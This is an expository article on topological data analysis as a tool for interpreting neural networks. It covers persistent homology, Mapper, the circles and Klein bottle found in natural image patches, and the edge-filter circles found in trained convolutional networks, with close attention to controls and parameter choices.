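# Topological data analysis of image and speech networks as a basis for interpretability

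## What topological data analysis measures in a neural network

Topological data analysis (TDA) is a family of methods that describe the shape of a data set by features that survive stretching and bending, such as clusters, loops and cavities. The methods grew out of the mathematical field of algebraic topology. Scientists have applied them to tumours, brain activity and market crashes, and between 2003 and 2009 to small patches of photographs. Since 2018 researchers have also applied them to neural networks, treating the numbers inside a trained network as the data set and studying the shape they form.

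Neural networks learn millions of parameters and turn each input into high-dimensional representations that people struggle to interpret (Purvine, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*). A common approach is to take one neuron at a time and synthesise the image that excites it most. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems with this method. The same neuron can respond to very different kinds of image, in which case the synthetic image is an unintelligible mix, and neurons do not operate in isolation. Even a perfect catalogue of single neurons would leave out how their joint responses are arranged. Projection methods such as t-SNE and UMAP do show joint responses, but they flatten the data into two dimensions, which distorts neighbourhoods and may lose a loop or fork in the original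 space.

In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023) name persistent homology and Mapper as the two TDA tools that have mattered most for deep networks. Both start from a point cloud (a set of vectors treated as points in space), or at least a table of distances between items.

### Where the points come from

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, holds its data at each stage as a grid with several numbers at every position. The first numbers from all the positions form one channel, the second numbers form another, and so on. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the grid. At each stop it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form one channel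 of the output.

A spatial filter is the part of a filter that applies to one input channel, and is often a 3×3 grid of weights. A layer with 64 input channels and 32 filters has 2,048 spatial filters. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, treat each 3×3 spatial filter as a point with nine coordinates. They subtract its mean and normalise it, so that a faint vertical edge and a strong one become the same point. The resulting point cloud describes only the weights and uses no input images.

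Activations, by contrast, change with every picture. In a layer with c output channels, the c values at one position for one input form an activation vector, which is a point with c coordinates. Rathore and colleagues fed 300,000 images to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and took one vector per image at a random position away from the border. One middle layer has 14×14 positions per image, so their point cloud for that layer contains about half a percent of its activation vectors for those images. Purvine and colleagues also tried using every position, the position with the longest vector, or positions that mostly cover the foreground or the background. These rules give different point clouds, which may not have the same shape.

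Most current language and speech models use transformers, which work on a sequence. In text the items of the sequence are tokens (words or pieces of words); in speech they are short slices of sound. Each layer contains several attention heads, and a head rebuilds the vector at every position as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, write this out for the language model BERT. With m tokens, each a vector of length d, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, the head computes

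A = softmax( (X·W_Q)(X·W_K)ᵀ / √d ), output = A·(X·W_V)

Training sets the three W matrices. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. The attention map A is an m × m table whose entry (i, j) is how heavily position i draws on position j.

An attention map is a weighted graph whose vertices are the positions. A large weight means a close relation, so converting weights to distances requires reversing the scale. The weight from position i to j can also differ from the weight from j to i, so the two must be combined into one number. *The Topological BERT* (2022) does both with a symmetric function that maps larger weights to smaller distances. A simple function of this kind would be one minus the larger of the two weights. These distances can violate the triangle inequality, but persistent homology does not require it. An analyst can also read each row of the map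 as a vector and treat the rows as a point cloud.

### Persistent homology

Given a point cloud and a distance threshold t, the Vietoris–Rips complex at scale t joins every two points that lie at most t apart. It also fills in the triangle between any three points that are all within t of one another, the tetrahedron between any four, and so on in higher dimensions. Equivalently, it contains every set of points whose diameter, the largest distance between two of its members, is at most t.

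The next step is to count the independent features in each dimension. These are connected components (H0), loops that are not filled in by triangles (H1), and enclosed cavities (H2). The counts are called Betti numbers and are written β0, β1, and β2.

The numbers of components and loops depend on the threshold t, and no single value of t is the right one. When t is very small, the points are all separate, and when it is very large, they form a single component with no holes. Persistent homology increases t from zero and records the values at which each feature appears (its birth) and disappears (its death). A component dies when it merges into another, and a loop dies when triangles fill it. A bar running from birth to death represents each feature, and its length is the feature's lifetime. The collection of bars is called the barcode.

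*GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (Zhang, Xiao and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the four corners of a square, an example small enough to work out by hand. If the sides have length 1, four of the six distances between corners are 1 and the other two, the diagonals, are √2, about 1.414.

| Threshold t | Edges | Filled triangles | Components (β0) | Loops (β1) |
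|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just under 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| from 1 to just under √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| √2 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the square's four corners starts an H0 bar at t = 0. At t = 1 all four sides appear and join the corners into one component, so three H0 bars end and one continues forever. The sides also enclose an empty middle, which starts an H1 bar. At t = √2 the diagonals appear and every three corners form a filled triangle. These triangles fill the loop, so the H1 bar ends after a lifetime of √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

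Researchers, including Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson, usually interpret a long bar as a real feature and say short bars are often noise. The square's bar is short partly because four points sample a loop poorly. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 give a loop that lasts from about 0.52 to about 1.73. Doubling every coordinate doubles every bar, so a lifetime is meaningful only relative to other lifetimes at the same scale. Papers also use different conventions, so the same data can give bars half as long in one paper as in another. *A Stable Measure of Similarity for Time Series using Persistent Homology* (2025) joins points up to 2ε apart and reports ε, which would put the square's loop between 0.5 and 0.71.

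The Vietoris–Rips rule is a shortcut for the Čech complex, which draws a ball around each point and fills a triangle only when all three balls share a spot. The textbook *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) explains that the Vietoris–Rips complex is easier to compute but can miss a hole that the balls leave open. For example, if three points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the Vietoris–Rips complex fills the triangle as soon as its edges appear, while the Čech complex keeps a small hole open until the balls' diameter reaches about 1.15.

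One way to decide which loops count as long-lived is to fix a lifetime cutoff and test it. Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) did this in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, using a noisy circle and a sheet with a hole, rolled up like a Swiss roll. They drew 20 random subsamples from each and ignored every loop with a lifetime of 0.25 or less. The circle gave one loop each time, and the sheet gave two. One of the sheet's loops goes around the hole, while the other comes from the way the sheet spirals through space and would vanish if the sheet were unrolled. With a cutoff of 0.30, 10% of the trials on the sheet fell outside the accepted range of one or two loops.

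Persistent homology measures the shape of a point cloud, using the space and distance the analyst chose. A loop among activation vectors may come from the concepts the network has learned or from the way the layer folds them into its coordinates, and the barcode alone does not show which.

Ballester and colleagues say the time and memory these computations require are probably the most critical drawback of TDA for networks. A cloud of 1,920 points contains about 1.2 billion triples, each a potential triangle. Components take much less computation than loops, which makes H0 attractive for large jobs, as in the 2022–2023 work on the attention maps of the speech model HuBERT. For higher dimensions, the software of Zhang and colleagues runs on graphics processors and is up to 30 times faster than the standard program, Ripser.

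### Loops in a graph

For a plain graph, with edges but no filled triangles, a short formula replaces the machinery:

β1 = edges − vertices + components

A connected graph without loops has one edge fewer than it has vertices, and each additional edge adds one independent loop. Kushnareva and colleagues analyze an attention map that BERT produced for the sentence "I love you". Dropping weights below 0.2 leaves a connected graph with 5 vertices and 6 edges, so it has 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 loops. A stricter threshold splits the graph into two components with no loops, which leaves 5 − 2 = 3 edges. As their threshold rises, the graph loses edges and splits into separate components, whereas a Vietoris–Rips complex starts as separate points that become connected as its scale increases.

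The two ways of counting loops give different results once the graph contains triangles. At threshold √2 the square has 6 edges, so as a graph it has 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops, while the Vietoris–Rips complex has none. Papers write β1 for both counts. For example, *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) uses β1 for the graph count.

The formula also shows that the topology of a network's wiring doesn't reflect what the network has learned. A fully connected network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons has 10 neurons and 22 connections, so its graph has 13 loops both before and after training. Ballester and colleagues note that two kinds of homology for network graphs have the same limitation, because their results depend on the layer sizes and ignore the weights, which training changes. An informative analysis therefore has to use the weights, the activations or the attention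 maps.

### Keeping the crowded part of the cloud

Real clouds contain stragglers, and a few points in the middle of a ring can bridge it early and cut its bar short. Density filtration removes them before the analysis. For each point, compute the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour; a small distance means a crowded neighbourhood. Then keep the densest fraction p of the points and discard the rest. (Despite the name, this is a single cut and has nothing to do with the growing sequence of complexes, which mathematicians also call a filtration.)

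Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 small networks on handwritten digits, each with 64 filters in its first layer, and pooled the 6,400 filters. They kept the 1,920 filters (p = 0.3) that were closest to their 200th nearest neighbor (k = 200). Any shape they find among these describes only the most common 30% of filters, though the networks also use the other 70%.

Researchers choose both k and p. A small k favors small, tight clusters, while a large k favors broad, crowded regions. In different experiments, the same authors used values of k from 10 to 200 and of p from 0.1 to 0.5. It is reasonable to adapt the settings to clouds of different sizes, but a shape that appears at only one setting is weaker evidence than one that holds over a range. Readers also need both numbers to know which cloud the barcode describes.

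### Mapper

A barcode shows how many loops there are, but not which filters or images lie on them. *HOLE* (2025) similarly criticises the usual numerical summaries of barcodes for discarding the link between a feature and the labelled points that compose it. Mapper, a four-step method that Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson introduced in 2007, keeps that link. According to *HOLE*, it has dominated topological visualisation of networks so far.

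1. Choose a lens, a function that assigns each point one number, or sometimes two or three.
2. Cut the range of the lens into overlapping intervals.
3. For each interval, gather the points whose lens value falls inside it and cluster them by a chosen distance between the original vectors.
4. Draw every cluster as a node, and link two nodes if their clusters share at least one point. Shared points exist because the intervals overlap.

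Rathore and colleagues illustrate the method with points from a noisy circle. Their lens is the distance from the lowest point, and they divide its range into three intervals with 30% overlap. The interval nearest the bottom gives one cluster, the middle interval gives two (the left and right arcs), and the farthest gives one. The resulting graph is a ring of four nodes and four links, which matches the loop in the data. With only two intervals, the graph would be two nodes joined by a single link.

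The analyst has to choose the lens, the number of intervals, their overlap, the distance, the clustering method and that method's settings. For their main graphs, Rathore and colleagues used the length of the activation vector as the lens, with 70 intervals and overlaps of 20%, 30% and 50%. They clustered with DBSCAN, a method that groups points in dense regions and needs a neighbourhood radius. They set this radius either to 1,000 for every layer or separately for each layer, at values between 260 and 1,750, which gave six graphs per layer. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson projected the filters onto the two directions in which they vary most, typically with 30 intervals and an overlap of two thirds. They say they kept these lenses for consistency and simplicity, and because they often gave the best-looking graphs. Choosing lenses by how the graphs look could favour the shape an analyst hopes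 to find, such as a circle.

Some researchers still tune these settings by eye. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025), which applies Mapper to the vectors a language model computes for whole texts, tries six lenses and chooses the settings after inspecting the graphs. Rathore and colleagues warn that users may adjust the parameters until the graph matches what they want to see, and they consider automatic tuning an unsolved problem. According to *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), too many intervals or too little overlap can scatter the data over many loosely connected nodes, too much overlap connects everything, and too few intervals leave hardly any nodes. It addresses these problems by selecting settings at which the graph stays stable.

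Loops are the least reliable feature of a Mapper graph. Sen and colleagues found that fine intervals can fill the graph with spurious loops even when the underlying shape is simple, an effect they call topological explosion. They also state that the number of loops in a Mapper graph need not match the Betti number of the data. Their tests cover two synthetic shapes and one set of handwritten digits, so the exact settings at which spurious loops appear will not carry over to network activations. But the mismatch follows from how Mapper graphs are constructed, so it can occur with any data. A loop in a Mapper graph is therefore only tentative evidence of a loop in the data, and the natural way to check it is to compute the barcode of the same points.

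### When a shape is more than a picture

Any point cloud, even one made of random numbers, yields a barcode and a Mapper graph, so obtaining them proves little. A topological result is more than a visualisation if it includes a measured invariant, a comparison with a control, a prediction on new data, or a change to the network that has the expected effect.

A measured invariant is a number or barcode that a stated procedure returns, such as a single H1 bar far longer than the rest. The appearance of a Mapper graph is not a measured invariant. The invariant shows that the point cloud has a certain shape, but not that the network learned it, since the shape could come from the preprocessing or from how the network was set up before training.

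Controls address that worry. The same computation can be run on an untrained network, on shuffled weights or on several copies of the network. Purvine and colleagues trained one architecture from 100 different random starting points to learn how much their measurements vary by chance. Another control compares the topological measure with something simpler. Ballester and colleagues report that Girrbach and colleagues did this for one of the most influential measures in the field and recovered most of its information from non-topological summaries. In their survey, Ballester and colleagues call for more ablation studies, which remove one ingredient at a time to see whether the result depends on it. Without such a comparison, a correlation between loops and accuracy may be due to something else, such as the size of the weights.

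Prediction tests whether the shape carries information about cases that were not used to find it. Kushnareva and colleagues, for example, trained a linear classifier on Betti numbers and barcode statistics of BERT's attention maps, then used it to distinguish human-written from machine-written texts it had not seen. Success would show that the maps contain the distinguishing information, but not that BERT uses it.

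Only changing the network can show whether it uses the structure that topological analysis finds. Deleting an attention head that a topological measure marks as redundant should reduce accuracy only slightly, and by less than deleting a head it marks as important. If a circular arrangement of filters is useful in a layer, building it in by hand should help the network learn, and should help more than building in another arrangement of the same size.

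## Circles and a Klein bottle in natural image patches, 2003–2009

Researchers found the circular arrangement of edge patterns in photographs before anyone looked for it in the filters of a trained network. The set of all possible photographs is too large to study directly, and almost no random array of pixels looks like anything recognizable. According to the review *Topology and Data* (Carlsson, 2009), the mathematician David Mumford concluded that small patches of photographs might be more useful to study.

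### The patch data set

Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, started from 4,167 black-and-white photographs of the Dutch town of Groningen and the countryside around it. From each photograph they drew 5,000 random patches of 3×3 pixels and kept the 1,000 with the highest contrast, which gave about 4.2 million patches. (Ghrist, in *Barcodes*, a survey of this work, gives roughly 8 million, which doesn't fit 1,000 patches per photograph.)

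A patch is a list of nine numbers, the logarithms of the brightness of its pixels. Its contrast is

‖x‖_D = √( Σ (x_i − x_j)² )

where the sum runs over the 12 pairs of pixels that share a side. For example, take a patch whose three columns have the values −1, 0 and 1. Its six horizontal pairs each differ by 1 and its six vertical pairs do not differ, so its contrast is √6.

Lee and colleagues then subtracted the mean from each patch and divided by the contrast. Stronger light on a scene adds the same constant to all nine logarithms, and subtracting the mean removes it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson later prepared network filters in much the same way, so the point clouds of patches and filters are comparable.

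Subtracting the mean leaves eight independent dimensions, and fixing the contrast leaves seven. After a change of coordinates, the patches lie on a 7-dimensional sphere, just as the points at distance 1 from a fixed point in ordinary space form a 2-dimensional sphere. The distance between two patches is the angle between them, measured at the sphere's centre.

The patches are scattered over the whole sphere, but very unevenly. Lee and colleagues divided the sphere into 17,520 cells and found that half of the patches lay in cells that made up less than 6% of the total volume. The most crowded cells contained blurred edges, so the researchers worked out where perfect edges would lie. A straight boundary between a light and a dark region has two parameters, its angle and its distance from the centre of the patch, so these edges form a 2-dimensional surface in the sphere.

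Half of the real patches lay within 26 degrees of this surface, in a region with 9% of the sphere's volume. Their density increased steadily towards the surface and, within about 10 degrees of it, was proportional to the distance to the power −2.5. Along the surface, the patches were concentrated around vertical and horizontal edges. This is good evidence that edges organise the patch space, although the other half of the patches lay more than 26 degrees from the surface. The analysis assumes a shape in advance and measures how well the data fit it, whereas computing a barcode does not require this assumption.

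### One circle, then three

Computing a barcode from millions of points was infeasible. de Silva and Carlsson (2004), in *Topological estimation using witness complexes*, reduced the work by building the complex on a small number of landmark points. Fifty landmarks, for example, have only 19,600 possible triangles. The remaining data points serve as witnesses that determine which landmarks are connected. Zhang (2024), in *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning*, defines a point as a witness for a group of landmarks at scale ε if each landmark in the group is at most ε farther from it than any landmark outside the group. At ε = 0, two landmarks can be joined only if those two are the nearest landmarks to some data point. The complex grows with ε, so it gives a barcode.

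de Silva and Carlsson tried the method on the patches of Lee and colleagues. Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, then made a systematic study of the crowded part of the patch space. Carlsson's review describes the procedure. The team drew 50,000 patches and used density filtration to keep the densest 30%, with two different values of k. They then chose 50 landmarks and computed the H1 barcode.

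With k = 300 there was one long bar among many short ones. It reappeared with different landmarks and with a new sample. The simplest shape with one loop is a circle. The patches were smooth gradients from dark to light in different directions, which suggested which circle it was. Rotating the gradient through 360 degrees produces all of them and returns to the first. A full turn is needed because a half turn swaps the dark and light sides, which gives the patch at the opposite point on the sphere. Carlsson and colleagues call this loop the primary circle. It runs along the middle of the edge surface that Lee and colleagues had described, through the edges that cross the centre of the patch.

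With k = 15, the barcode had five longer bars, again stable across samples. The smaller k can preserve thin, dense strands that k = 300 blurs into their sparser surroundings. Ghrist reports the same counts, one for k = 300 and five for k = 15, when keeping the densest 25% of points.

Five loops could come from many shapes. Five separate circles would have five components, whereas Ghrist notes that the H0 barcode led the team to a connected arrangement. They settled on the primary circle plus two secondary circles. A secondary circle keeps the direction fixed and changes the pattern from a gradient to a line and back. Here are four stages of the secondary circle whose patterns vary from left to right, with higher numbers for lighter pixels. (The values come before subtracting the mean and dividing by the contrast.)

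| Stage | Left column | Middle column | Right column | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | dark vertical line |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | gradient, dark to light |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | light vertical line |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | gradient, light to dark |

After stage 4 the circle returns to stage 1. Stages 2 and 4 also belong to the primary circle, so the two circles cross there. The other secondary circle goes through the same stages with patterns that vary from top to bottom, and crosses the primary circle at the two vertical gradients. The two secondary circles share no patches.

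The graph formula β1 = edges − vertices + components confirms the count. The four crossings are the vertices. They cut the primary circle into four arcs and each secondary circle into two, which makes eight edges. The graph is connected, so β1 = 8 − 4 + 1 = 5.

The barcode is much stronger evidence for the number five than for this arrangement of three circles. Carlsson acknowledges that several models were possible, and says the team confirmed only informally that the patches on the three circles are the ones in the crowded regions.

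### The Klein bottle

The three circles leave out many plausible patterns, such as a diagonal line or a pattern halfway between a slanted gradient and a slanted line. Carlsson and colleagues asked whether the circles lie on a surface that includes these patterns too.

Give the pixels coordinates x and y, each equal to −1, 0 or 1. For a direction θ1, the position of a pixel along that direction is

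t = x cos θ1 + y sin θ1

Now take the patches

p(θ1, θ2) = sin θ2 · t + cos θ2 · (2t² − 1)

and subtract the mean and normalise as before. The term t is a gradient in the direction θ1. The term 2t² − 1 is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it is a dark line at right angles to θ1. The angle θ2 sets the mixture. With θ1 = 0, the values θ2 = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° give exactly the four stages in the table.

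Two independent angles would describe a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, if every pair of angles gave a different patch. But some pairs coincide. Adding π to θ1 reverses the direction and changes t to −t. If θ2 also changes to −θ2, then

p(θ1 + π, −θ2) = sin(−θ2) · (−t) + cos(−θ2) · (2t² − 1)
= sin θ2 · t + cos θ2 · (2t² − 1)
= p(θ1, θ2)

The two minus signs in the first term cancel, and the second term stays the same because t is squared and cos(−θ2) = cos θ2.

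Every patch therefore already appears with θ1 between 0 and π. Each such θ1 has a full circle of θ2 values, and these circles form a tube. At θ1 = π the patches are the same as at θ1 = 0, but with θ2 running backwards. Joining the ends of the tube with this reversal gives a Klein bottle, a closed surface without an inside, instead of the torus that joining them directly would give. A Klein bottle has to pass through itself in ordinary space, but not in a 7-dimensional sphere.

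All three circles lie on this surface. The two secondary circles are traced by varying θ2 while θ1 is fixed at 0 or π/2. The primary circle consists of the gradients, at θ2 = π/2 and θ2 = −π/2. These two lines along the tube form a single loop because the reversed gluing joins the end of each to the beginning of the other.

Carlsson gives a version of this derivation for smooth functions on a disc. It starts from all quadratic polynomials that vary in only one direction and arrives at the same surface, a Klein bottle. The derivation is about formulas, so it does not show whether real patches fill that surface.

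### Looking for the surface in the data

A Klein bottle should give one H2 bar as well as the bars for its loops. The team first kept k = 15 and admitted the densest 40% or 50% of the sample, but no long H2 bar appeared. They then turned to the full data set with k = 100 and kept the densest 10%. The k needed for a comparably local density estimate grows with the number of points, so k = 100 among 4.2 million patches is about as local as k = 1 among 50,000. A sample of 10,000 patches from this dense set clearly showed the three circles but no H2 bar, and enlarging the sample did not produce one.

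They suspected that parts of the surface had too few data points. Gradients are more common than lines, and vertical and horizontal patterns are more common than slanted ones, so slanted lines should be rarest. They picked 30 random slanted lines from the model, found the real patches closest to each in the dense set, and added these to the sample. The barcodes now showed one component, two loops and one H2 feature, with the loops lasting from a scale of about 0.15 to 0.35.

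These added patches come from photographs, so the surface has a basis in real data, but the team used the model to choose them, and the H2 bar didn't appear without them. Because the data are scattered all over the sphere, every model patch has some nearest real patch, so the strength of this evidence depends on how near those patches were. Adding points from the whole theoretical surface gave the same Betti numbers, which Carlsson takes as a strong sign that the two surfaces are the same. The result supports the view that they are compatible, though this test also adds the expected shape to the data. Carlsson describes the patches as concentrated around a Klein bottle, with much lower density at the slanted lines. Of the three findings, the single circle required the least intervention and the Klein bottle the most. Ghrist likewise calls the H2 barcodes more volatile than those for loops.

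The numbers 1, 2 and 1 also fit a torus. To tell a Klein bottle from a torus, the team repeated the calculation with different coefficients. Computing homology involves adding and subtracting pieces of a shape, and the analyst chooses the arithmetic. For example, 1 + 1 = 0 in arithmetic modulo 2, but 1 + 1 = 2 in arithmetic modulo 3.

A circle c of θ2 comes back unchanged after sliding once along a torus, but on a Klein bottle it comes back reversed, as −c. Loops that can slide into each other are equal in homology, so on the Klein bottle c = −c, or 2c = 0. This is always true modulo 2, so c still counts as a loop, but modulo 3 it forces c to be zero, leaving one loop instead of two.

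The H2 feature behaves similarly. It comes from dividing the surface into triangles and adding them all up. Every edge belongs to two triangles, so its two contributions cancel modulo 2 and the surface counts as closed. Modulo 3, they cancel only if the two triangles have matching orientations. All neighbouring triangles can be made to match on a torus, but not on a Klein bottle.

| Surface | β0, β1, β2 modulo 2 | β0, β1, β2 modulo 3 |
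|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Klein bottle | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Carlsson reports that the modulo 3 result for the patches matched the Klein bottle. This rules out the torus for the enlarged sample, but it can't correct for how the team selected the extra patches.

A patch close to the Klein bottle can be described with four numbers instead of nine: two angles, a mean and a contrast. Carlsson and colleagues were developing an image compression method based on this. Love, Filippenko and colleagues later used patterns from the surface as fixed filters in image networks (*Topological Deep Learning*, 2021).

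### What the shape depends on

The density settings matter most, since k alone changes the number of loops found from one to five. None of the shapes describes the whole patch space, which spreads over the entire sphere.

The contrast cut removes 80% of the patches before the analysis begins. Large areas of sky or wall produce nearly constant patches, and dividing them by their tiny contrast would magnify any noise. Lee and colleagues say the qualitative results of their density measurements, which came before the barcodes, seem very robust to the exact cutoff.

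The primary circle also requires edges in all directions. If photographs contained only vertical edges, only the lines of one secondary circle would connect a dark-to-light gradient with its reverse. Any collection of pictures with straight edges and lines at every angle would contain the kinds of patches that make up the Klein bottle, so the result is more about edges and lines in general than about the photographs from Groningen. Data whose two axes mean different things may not have edges and lines at every angle.

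Vertical and horizontal lines are especially common in photographs. This could come from the world, where upright objects are stable, or from the camera's square pixel grid. Ghrist describes a repeat of the experiment with the camera held at 45 degrees, in which the secondary circles followed the true vertical and horizontal rather than the pixel grid. The team also found the three circles in 5×5 patches, where the grid should matter less. Carlsson nevertheless believes both causes contribute. The tilted-camera experiment seems the better test because it separates the two causes, and it suggests that the world is the main one.

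The measuring device can also change the shape. Lee and colleagues studied about 790,000 patches from range images, in which a laser scanner records the distance to the nearest object at each pixel. These patches formed tight clusters around the 510 patterns with only two values, rather than spreading along a smooth surface. Around 80% lay within 30 degrees of such a pattern, in 0.14% of the sphere's volume. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how each device records a pixel. A camera averages the light within the pixel, so an edge moving across it produces every intermediate grey. The scanner usually records the nearer distance, so the value jumps.

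Li and Xia (2020), in *On the local behavior of spaces of range image patches*, nevertheless found subsets with the topology of a Klein bottle in range images, for patches from 3×3 to 11×11 pixels, and circles at three of the five sizes. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* extends the search in photographs to 8×8 and 9×9 patches and reports subsets shaped like a circle and a Klein bottle. These results make it unlikely that the shapes are peculiar to 3×3 patches. But they show only that some subsets have these shapes, which is a weaker claim than one about where most of the data lie. Range images can contain such subsets even though most of their patches lie in the clusters that Lee and colleagues found.

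### Recordings from the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, detects edges and lines, so it was a natural place to look for similar shapes. The Science News article *The squint method of data analysis* suggested that the Klein bottle might help explain how the brain makes sense of images.

Carlsson's review describes a study of this area in macaque monkeys. Earlier experiments with voltage-sensitive dyes had suggested that, without visual input, its activity moves through the same patterns that edges at different angles produce. The study used 10×10 grids of electrodes and recorded for 20 to 30 minutes with the monkeys' eyes covered, and again while they watched film clips. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second segments and took the five most active neurons in each. They counted each neuron's firings in 200 intervals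 of 50 milliseconds, which gave 200 points with five coordinates each.

The most common results were the Betti numbers of a circle (1, 1, 0) and of a sphere (1, 0, 1). The team compared these results with simulations of neurons firing at random, in which H1 or H2 bars longer than 30% of the cloud's diameter had a probability below 0.005. The same shapes appeared when the eyes were covered and when film was shown, though in different proportions.

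This control is convincing evidence that the recordings contain some structure, but it doesn't identify that structure. A circle could represent the direction of an edge, but nobody had matched its points to directions, and edge direction alone would not explain a sphere. The researchers also looked for regular bodily rhythms, which could produce loops, and found no significant sign of them. Carlsson writes that the team did not yet understand what produced the shapes.

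## Circles in the filters of trained image networks, 2018–2019

Ten years after the photograph study, Carlsson used the same method on neural networks. In *A look at the topology of convolutional neural networks*, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018) trained over a thousand small convolutional networks and asked whether the networks' 3×3 spatial filters form the same shapes as 3×3 patches of photographs. They trained the networks on two standard datasets, MNIST (greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also examined VGG16 and VGG19, larger networks that others had trained on the ImageNet photographs. The study also appears under the title *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*.

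They prepared the filters much like the patches, including the density cut, but did not first discard low-contrast filters. After normalisation, a filter whose weights are all close to zero counts as much as a strong one. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected over 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 trained networks and found that such filters made up 12% of a layer on average. The density cut probably removes most of them, because normalising them leaves noise that points in all directions.

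### Handwritten digits

The digit networks have two convolutional layers, with 64 and 32 filters. Each layer is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 block. The networks end with a fully connected layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs, one for each digit. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 of these networks on 40,000 batches of 128 images, to an accuracy of about 99%. A greyscale image has one channel, so each first-layer filter is a single spatial filter. The 100 networks have 6,400 first-layer filters in total, and the density cut reduces these to 1,920.

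The Mapper graph of these points is a ring. The average filters around the ring are edges whose direction turns steadily, as on the primary circle of the photograph study. The team computed the barcode from a witness complex with 100 landmarks, and it has one long H0 bar and one long H1 bar. They got almost identical results from networks with only one convolutional layer, and found the circle in three other configurations, one with 256 first-layer filters.

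The result for the second layer is much less clear. This layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 spatial filters per network, or 204,800 in all. Even after cutting these to the densest 10%, with k = 10, the team found only a "very weak" primary circle. *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Gabrielsson, 2018), a second account of the study, describes this layer as more diffuse and adds that the barcode did not confirm a loop.

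To judge what the first-layer ring means, it helps to write the filters out. Let X be the gradient from left to right, with −1, 0 and 1 in its three columns, and let Y be the same gradient from bottom to top. The primary circle consists of the filters

cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

after normalisation. These are all mixtures of two fixed patterns. Mixtures aX + bY with arbitrary a and b fill a flat plane, which has no hole. Normalising divides each of them by its length, which is proportional to √(a² + b²), and so pushes the whole plane (apart from its centre) onto the circle. A loop will therefore appear in any collection of filters that are mostly mixtures of X and Y, provided that every direction occurs. The long H1 bar is good evidence that the dense filters are like this, but it says little beyond that.

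### What random filters would show

If the nine weights of each filter were independent draws from a normal distribution, subtracting the mean and dividing by the length would spread the filters evenly over the 7-dimensional sphere. The density cut would then keep points that lie close together by chance. These points would fill a disc when projected onto two directions, and their barcode should have no long H1 bar.

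Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report no such control for their shapes. Their training runs partly compensate for this, because Carlsson and Gabrielsson describe the first-layer filters of the greyscale CIFAR-10 networks as near random after 100 batches, before a circle forms. The preprocessing alone is therefore unlikely to create the circle.

A stricter control would use random filters whose nine weights have the same variances and correlations as those of the trained filters. If X and Y dominate the trained filters, these random filters would also form a ring once normalised, so the ring would add little to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The study doesn't include this comparison either. It seems to matter more than the comparison with pure noise, because it would test whether the ring reflects more than the two leading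 directions.

Pooling raises a different problem, because the ring describes 100 networks taken together. Any one of them might have edges at only a few angles, while the others fill the gaps. The 1,920 dense filters average about 19 per network, and a single first layer, with 64 filters, is too small to check for a ring. Gavrikov and Keuper found that when they retrained networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, most designs ended up with very similar distributions of filters, which gives some support for pooling in general. But they compared the distributions one principal direction at a time, so their result does not show that each network has its own ring.

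### Photographs in grey and in colour

The CIFAR-10 networks have a similar design, but the results vary much more. The table lists the main runs that pool several networks. In each run, p and the size of the cloud determine the number of filters kept.

| Images | Layer | Networks | k | p | Filters kept | Reported shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.30 | 1,920 | primary circle |
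| MNIST | 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 20,480 | very weak primary circle |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 | 3,200 | five clusters |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 2 | 100 | 15 | 0.10 | 20,480 | primary circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 60 | 200 | 0.14 | 1,613 | primary circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 60 | 100 | 0.35 | 4,032 | three circles |
| CIFAR-10, colour, no max-pooling | 1 | 82 | 200 | 0.32 | 3,779 | primary circle crossing another circle |

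The first-layer filters of networks trained on greyscale images matched the photograph study least closely. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson converted the training photographs to greyscale and trained 100 networks for 70,000 batches, to a test accuracy of about 77%. The first-layer filters formed five clusters, including some around horizontal and vertical lines. Filters from another 48 networks, with only one convolutional layer, also formed five clusters, but none around lines. They could not find a significant primary circle in either set of filters.

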